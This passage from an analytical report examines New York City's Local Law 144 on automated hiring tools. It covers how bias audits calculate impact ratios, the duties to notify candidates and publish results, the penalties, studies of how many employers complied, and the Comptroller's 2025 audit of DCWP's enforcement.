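A more basic problem is that the exemption depends on a group's share of the data, while the reliability of its ratio depends mostly on the number of people in the group. In the rule's second example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and two of the combined groups have four people each. Four people are 2.4 percent of 168, so the auditor must calculate ratios for both groups. But in a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900.

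The résumé example also contains a mistake. The comparison by race lists 408 Hispanic or Latino applicants and 204 selections, but the comparison by race and sex combined has 395 applicants and 172 selections. The second pair of figures fits the totals for men and women. With those figures, the ratio for Hispanic or Latino applicants falls from 0.97 to 0.84, among the lowest of any racial or ethnic group. The mistake does not affect the formulas, but it shows why someone should check an auditor's tables against each other.

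### Tools that give scores

Many tools give each candidate a score and leave the employer to decide who goes forward. Under the first proposal, the auditor would have divided each group's average score by that of the highest-scoring group, as National Law Review's *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* reported. In the second proposal and the final rule, the auditor compares scoring rates instead:

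- **Scoring rate** = people in a group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ all people in that group with a score
- **Impact ratio** = the group's scoring rate ÷ the scoring rate of the group with the highest rate

TruEra had recommended the change because the ratio of average scores depends on the scale. If two groups average 40 and 50, the ratio is 0.80. If the vendor adds 100 points to everyone's score, the ratio becomes 0.93, although every candidate keeps the same rank. The median method gives the same result on both scales.

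But each method can miss a large gap:

| Group A's scores | Group B's scores | Ratio of averages | Ratio of shares above the median | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of 90, five of 10 | Ten of 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | A cut-off at 60 admits only A |
| Five of 95, five of 40 | Five of 60, five of 45 | 0.78 | 1.00 | The top five are all from A |

In the first row, both groups average 50, so the original method shows no disparity. In the second row, half of each group scores above the median of 52.5, so the current method shows no disparity. But an employer that interviews the five highest scorers in the second row will interview nobody from group B.

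SIOP told DCWP that the median method appears in no authoritative text on adverse impact and ignores the cut-off an employer actually uses. Credo AI suggested calculating the ratio at the 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles, since employers more often choose from the top of the list than from the top half. This would show the gap in the second row without requiring extra data. But it would work badly in small samples. In the "culture fit" example, only about eight of the 168 people would be above the 95th percentile, and the auditor would have to divide them among 14 combined groups.

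Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, tested both methods on real scores that February. They worked at Holistic AI, which sells AI audits, and had data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company. The company had trained ten models to score people from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cut-off. For each model, the researchers checked gender and ethnicity separately, making 20 comparisons, and treated any ratio below 0.8 as a sign of bias. In four comparisons, the median and the company's real cut-off gave different verdicts for one group:

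| Model and group | Ratio of averages | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the real cut-off | Average ratio over all cut-offs | Share of cut-offs with a ratio of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Black | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.761 | 0.50 |
| 2, Asian | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 | 0.829 | 0.50 |
| 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 | 0.828 | 0.65 |
| 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 | 0.839 | 0.66 |

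The median and the averages both failed to show a gap in the same three of the four cases. The first was nearly a tie, but the other two gaps were substantial. In the fourth case, under model 3, Black candidates had a ratio of 0.697 at the real cut-off. The median showed that gap (0.719) and the averages did not (0.841), so DCWP's change was an improvement in that case.

The last two columns show the researchers' proposed alternatives, which cover every possible cut-off but do not clearly solve the problem. The average over all cut-offs stays above 0.8 for both groups of multiracial candidates, so it misses the same two gaps as the median. The other measure flags all four cases, including Asian candidates under model 2, even though their ratio was 0.912 at the cut-off the company used. Filippi and colleagues accept that when an employer has a known cut-off, the auditor should calculate the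 ratio at that cut-off. DCWP did not require this for scoring tools, although it would have been the most useful addition.

The median method also fails when a tool uses only a few scores. If a tool rates people from one to five and more than half get a five, the median is five and nobody scores above it. Every group's rate is then zero, and there is no ratio to calculate. The Partnership asked how auditors should handle employers that group scores into bands, but the final rule does not mention bands.

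### No pass mark

A tool cannot fail the audit. In the "culture fit" example, 25 percent of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75 percent of Hispanic or Latino men, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Ten of the 14 combined groups have ratios below 0.8. Neither the law nor the rule forbids an employer from using that tool once the employer has published the results and given notice. The FAQ states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results".

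Neither the law nor DCWP's rule mentions a threshold of 0.8, or four-fifths. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work in the audit business, are therefore partly wrong when they write that the law relies on the four-fifths rule but does not enforce it. The confusion may come from DCWP's statement that its calculations are consistent with a section of the federal guidelines on employee selection that also contains the four-fifths rule.

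The employer with the "culture fit" tool would still be at risk under older discrimination law, because a ratio of 0.33 is far below four-fifths. DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

Under a strict pass mark of 0.8, the résumé tool would have failed because its ratio for 17 women was 0.789, but it would have passed if it had selected one more of them. A workable pass mark would need a minimum group size or a test of whether the gap could be due to chance.

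### What the ratios leave out

An audit may also miss bias that builds up over several stages of hiring. Credo AI gave the example of a tool with an impact ratio of 0.81, followed by managers whose decisions have the same ratio. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.81 × 0.81, or 0.66, which fails. Credo AI asked whether auditors should examine the tool alone or the whole process, and Cen and Alur found the question still open after the final rule. The choice can change the published figures. The rule also does not settle whether interviews or job offers count as selection, so Lam and colleagues make clients justify which they use.

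The audit does not have to compare candidates by age or disability, which the Council had dropped from the bill. Data & Society wanted auditors to test for whatever bias a tool's inputs make likely. It cited an audit in which journalists found that software for inferring personality from video interviews gave different results when candidates wore glasses or a headscarf. Such a tool might disadvantage people because of a disability or their religion without affecting any ratio by sex or race. Stoyanovich told DCWP that age discrimination was the most prominent theme in readers' comments on a newspaper article she had co-written about hiring software.

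The usual reply is that employers do not have the data. Raghavan had made this point to the Council, and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, repeated it to DCWP. It is a good argument against requiring ratios for disability, sexual orientation or religion, but it is weaker for age, because employers could ask about age on the same voluntary form as sex and race. Auditors may add calculations beyond DCWP's required minimum, but employers have little reason to pay for them.

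An auditor also does not have to check whether a tool works, although Stoyanovich had urged such a check since 2020. She and her colleagues had tested two products that infer personality from applicants' documents. Crystal often gave different profiles for the same résumé submitted as a PDF and as plain text. Humantic AI gave different profiles for the same person's résumé and LinkedIn page. Defenders of the narrower audit can argue that the Council wrote a law about bias, and that an employer sued over a test's disparate impact may have to show that the test relates to the job. But a useless tool that treats all groups alike may never lead to such a lawsuit.

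Some newer research tests individual decisions instead of comparing totals. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes this as a complement to the city's ratios, though its threshold for flagging a decision transferred poorly from one dataset to another. *AgentFairBench* (2026) gives AI agents made-up profiles and checks whether changing only the name, to one associated with a different group, changes the decision or lowers the score. It also measures whether an agent asks for more evidence about candidates from some groups than from others, which audits under Local Law 144 do not examine.

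## Notice, publication, penalties and what enforcement found

The law relies largely on disclosure because no audit result stops an employer from using a tool. Employers are supposed to tell candidates that software will assess them and let anyone look up how it treated earlier applicants.

### Notice to candidates

Under Local Law 144, an employer that plans to screen people with an AEDT must tell each candidate or employee who lives in the city at least ten business days beforehand. In the same notice, the employer must list the job qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The employer must also disclose what type of data it collects for the tool, where the data come from and how long it keeps them. It can either post these details about data on its website or send them within 30 days to anyone who asks in writing.

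DCWP's final rule tightened the duty to disclose data practices and loosened the duty to give advance notice. It requires employers to post this information about data on the employment section of their websites and also to answer written requests. But an employer can give the ten-day notice on the same web page, instead of in a job posting or by mail or email. According to DCWP's FAQ, a website notice does not have to be specific to a position, and the employer may start using the tool ten business days after posting the notice, regardless of when it advertises the job.

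The waiting period therefore matters only when an employer first adopts a tool. An employer that posts its notice in January can advertise a job in June and have software score an applicant the afternoon she applies, because the notice has already been up for more than ten business days. A single notice covering every job at a large company is also unlikely to include much about the qualifications that matter for the job she wants.

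There was a practical reason to allow notice on a website. If employers had to notify each applicant individually, they would have to hold every application for two weeks before screening it. This delay was NYU Langone's main complaint when it asked for an exemption for health care. A hospital that posts the notice on its website has to wait only once. DCWP could have kept that advantage and still required employers to repeat the notice in each job advertisement, without a new waiting period, so that people would at least see it before applying.

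### Asking for an alternative

The law requires the notice to "allow a candidate to request an alternative selection process or accommodation". DCWP's rule requires the notice to explain how to make such a request, "if available", but states that nothing in the rules requires an employer to provide an alternative selection process. A candidate may therefore ask for a person to assess her application, but the employer may refuse. A candidate with a disability may be entitled to an accommodation under other laws.

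The disability and civil rights groups that wrote to Cumbo in February 2021 wanted a firm right to opt out. Under the rule, an employer can comply by giving instructions for making a request, even if it turns down every one. DCWP could reasonably argue that the Council wrote "request" and that a rule cannot create a duty the Council left out, but it could still have required employers to consider each request and reply.

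The law firm DLA Piper misread the clause in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which says candidates have a right to "opt out" of the tool by requesting an alternative. Local Law 144 gives them no such right, and they can be sure of avoiding the software only by not applying.

### What employers must publish

Before using a tool, an employer must publish:

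- the date of the most recent audit;
- the source of the data and an explanation of them;
- the number of people assessed whose sex or race is unknown;
- the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate and the impact ratio for each group, apart from the ratios of small groups that the auditor may leave out;
- the "distribution date", which DCWP defined, confusingly, as the date the employer began using the tool.

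This information must be "clear and conspicuous" on the employment section of the employer's website, or behind a clearly labelled link. It must stay there for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

The list does not include the name of the tool, its vendor or the auditor. DCWP's FAQ asks anyone who complains to give the "name and type of AEDT", but a candidate whose employer has published nothing will rarely know either.

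Employers do not have to send their audits to the city, and DCWP has no public collection of them. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors for audits. They found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, published by early November 2024. They also saw employers and auditors posting new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly, so they left it out.

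The rule seems to let employers overwrite old audit results, since it requires them to publish only the most recent audit. Without the older figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a tool's ratios are getting better or worse. DCWP could easily have prevented this loss by requiring employers to email it a copy of each audit.

### Penalties

The law sets a civil penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and for any others on the same day. Each later violation costs between $500 and $1,500. Every day on which an employer uses a tool without a current audit, or without publishing the summary, is a separate violation. The most an employer can owe for 30 days of unaudited use is therefore:

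$500 + (29 × $1,500) = $44,000

The minimum penalty for 30 days of violations is about $14,500, because each day after the first costs at least $500 and the first has no minimum. The maximum for a full year is $546,500. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) gives $547,500, apparently because it counts the first day at $1,500 too.

These sums exclude missed notices, which count as separate violations. The law refers to a failure to notify "a candidate or an employee", but does not specify whether an employer commits one violation for each person it fails to notify. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reports that an auditor raised this question, and points out that a fine for each candidate would drastically increase the cost.

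Suppose the employer in the example also screens ten city residents a day without notice. Over the 30 days, penalties for the missed notices add up to $440,000 if each person counts as one violation, ten times the maximum for the missing audit, or $44,000 if each day does. The words "a candidate" favour the larger figure. But an employer that could have notified everyone with a single web page would argue that it made one omission and that penalizing it for each of 300 people is disproportionate.

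### Who can bring a case

The city can seek penalties at its Office of Administrative Trials and Hearings or at another agency that hears such cases. The corporation counsel, the city's chief lawyer, can also ask a court on DCWP's behalf to order an employer to comply. Civil rights groups had asked for a new right to sue but did not get one, so a rejected candidate has no new claim over a missing audit.

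The law preserves candidates' existing rights to bring civil actions and the power of the city's Commission on Human Rights to enforce the city's discrimination law. A low published ratio could help a candidate who sues for discrimination, so an employer with a bad result has a reason to keep it off the website. The daily penalty for hiding an audit is the same as for never having one, and the employer pays it only if DCWP finds out, whereas a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more.

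### How many employers complied

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites for audits and notices as part of a study by Wright and colleagues. They searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer.

| Employers searched | Number | Audit found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
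| With no jobs open in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. The notice figures are probably too low, because the students did not submit applications and would have missed any notice sent by email. The audit figures do not have this problem, because audits must be on a website, but some were hard to find, and the researchers obtained two only by writing to employers. The sample also came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and compliance may be different in shops and warehouses.

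In the table, 253 employers with city jobs, or 95 percent, have no visible audit, but not all of them necessarily broke the law. Some may use no hiring software, and others may use it without meeting DCWP's three-part test. The rest may be in breach. They may not have heard of the law, may be using a tool while they wait for an auditor, or may have an audit that they decided not to publish.

Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because they do not know how many the law covers. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used AEDTs elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, which is lawful and means it has nothing to publish. If every employer had to declare whether it used hiring software and why it thought the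 law did or did not apply, investigators would at least have a starting point for checking compliance.

Gerchick and colleagues had the same difficulty with a larger search. They found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, though more than 98 percent of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report they cite. The gap overstates the likely number of violations, because a program that only stores and searches applications falls outside the law, and some of these companies may hire few people in the city.

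There is better evidence that some employers hide bad results. The audits that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 measurements, and only nine impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began their search. The employer did not answer when the researchers asked about the report, and may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

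Part of the difference has an innocent explanation, since auditors used the 2 percent exemption to leave out about a fifth of the ratios, probably including some of the most erratic. The auditors' estimate also comes from a small study, in which Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 people between July 2023 and January 2024. But auditors gain little by reporting that their own clients break the law, so their account of unpublished audits is fairly credible.

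Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had "failed to create an effective auditing regime", mainly because it left auditors, vendors and employers to settle its key terms. Their study is not fully independent of the Cornell one, because the two share two authors from Data & Society, which had asked DCWP for a broader rule. But the counts of published audits do not depend on anyone's view of the rule, and Gerchick's team, with different authors, also found few.

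### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office published an audit of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper. The state auditors interviewed staff at DCWP, the Commission on Human Rights and the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, they also tested the complaint system and repeated DCWP's own review of published bias audits.

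DCWP received two complaints in those two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Both probably arrived late in the period, because a DCWP spokesperson said in September 2024 that the agency had received none, as reported in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*.

One reason for the low number was the city's 311 telephone line, which people are supposed to use for complaints. The state auditors made 12 test calls, and only three reached DCWP. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. A better telephone line would have had a limited effect, however, because candidates who get no notice usually do not know that software assessed them and so have no reason to call.

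DCWP had also checked 32 companies that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as publishing audits, and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. DCWP's staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which might explain the difference.

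The 17 violations are potential ones, and one company may account for several of them, so they do not show that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law. Both reviews covered only companies that had published something. They left out the much larger number of employers with no visible audit, where the more serious breaches are likely to be.

Researchers and the Comptroller disagree about whether DCWP could have looked for those breaches. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives DCWP no proactive powers of investigation. Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's view that proactive enforcement is allowed but rare. The Comptroller's view is better supported. Local Law 144 contains no special powers of investigation, but it does not require DCWP to wait for a complaint, and anyone can check an employer's website. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, according to *Don't Try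 This in New York City* (2026), a guide to the department's enforcement by the law firm WilmerHale.

DCWP replied to the audit that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The point about resources is fair, and critics of the bill had predicted the problem in 2020, but the claim about evidence is weak. DCWP had few complaints partly because calls were not reliably reaching it, as most of the test calls never did. It had found few violations partly because it missed most of the potential ones in the material it reviewed.

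DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more help from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all the potential violations the auditors had found, though it might look at some. An employer that published nothing therefore faced little more risk of enforcement after the audit than before, unless someone complained.

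### Enforcement in late 2026

DCWP has since become much more aggressive. Its commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani, Sam Levine, used to run the Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Consumer Protection. According to WilmerHale, DCWP now has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers. In July 2026, DCWP announced settlements worth more than $2.3 million with Walgreens and three other companies over scheduling and paid time off, according to Law360's *NYC Hits Walgreens, 3 Others With $2.3M In Worker Pay Fines*.

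Those cases arose under other laws, but Levine's plans for AI could lead the department to use Local Law 144. The strategy he set out in autumn 2026 emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November WilmerHale named algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advised companies to inventory their AEDTs.

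Little so far suggests that this has led to a case under the hiring law. DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed no enforcement action in August 2026. That is weak evidence, because DCWP seems to have neglected the page, which still had a note that enforcement "will begin" on 5 July 2023.

An amendment to the law also does not appear to be close. WilmerHale advised companies to follow two pending bills, the POWER Act and the UNCAP Act, and proposed rules on junk fees and AI chatbots, but did not list any amendment to Local Law 144. The UNCAP Act, introduced on 12 November, would let DCWP challenge unconscionable business practices without first writing a rule against them, but it is meant to protect consumers rather than job applicants.
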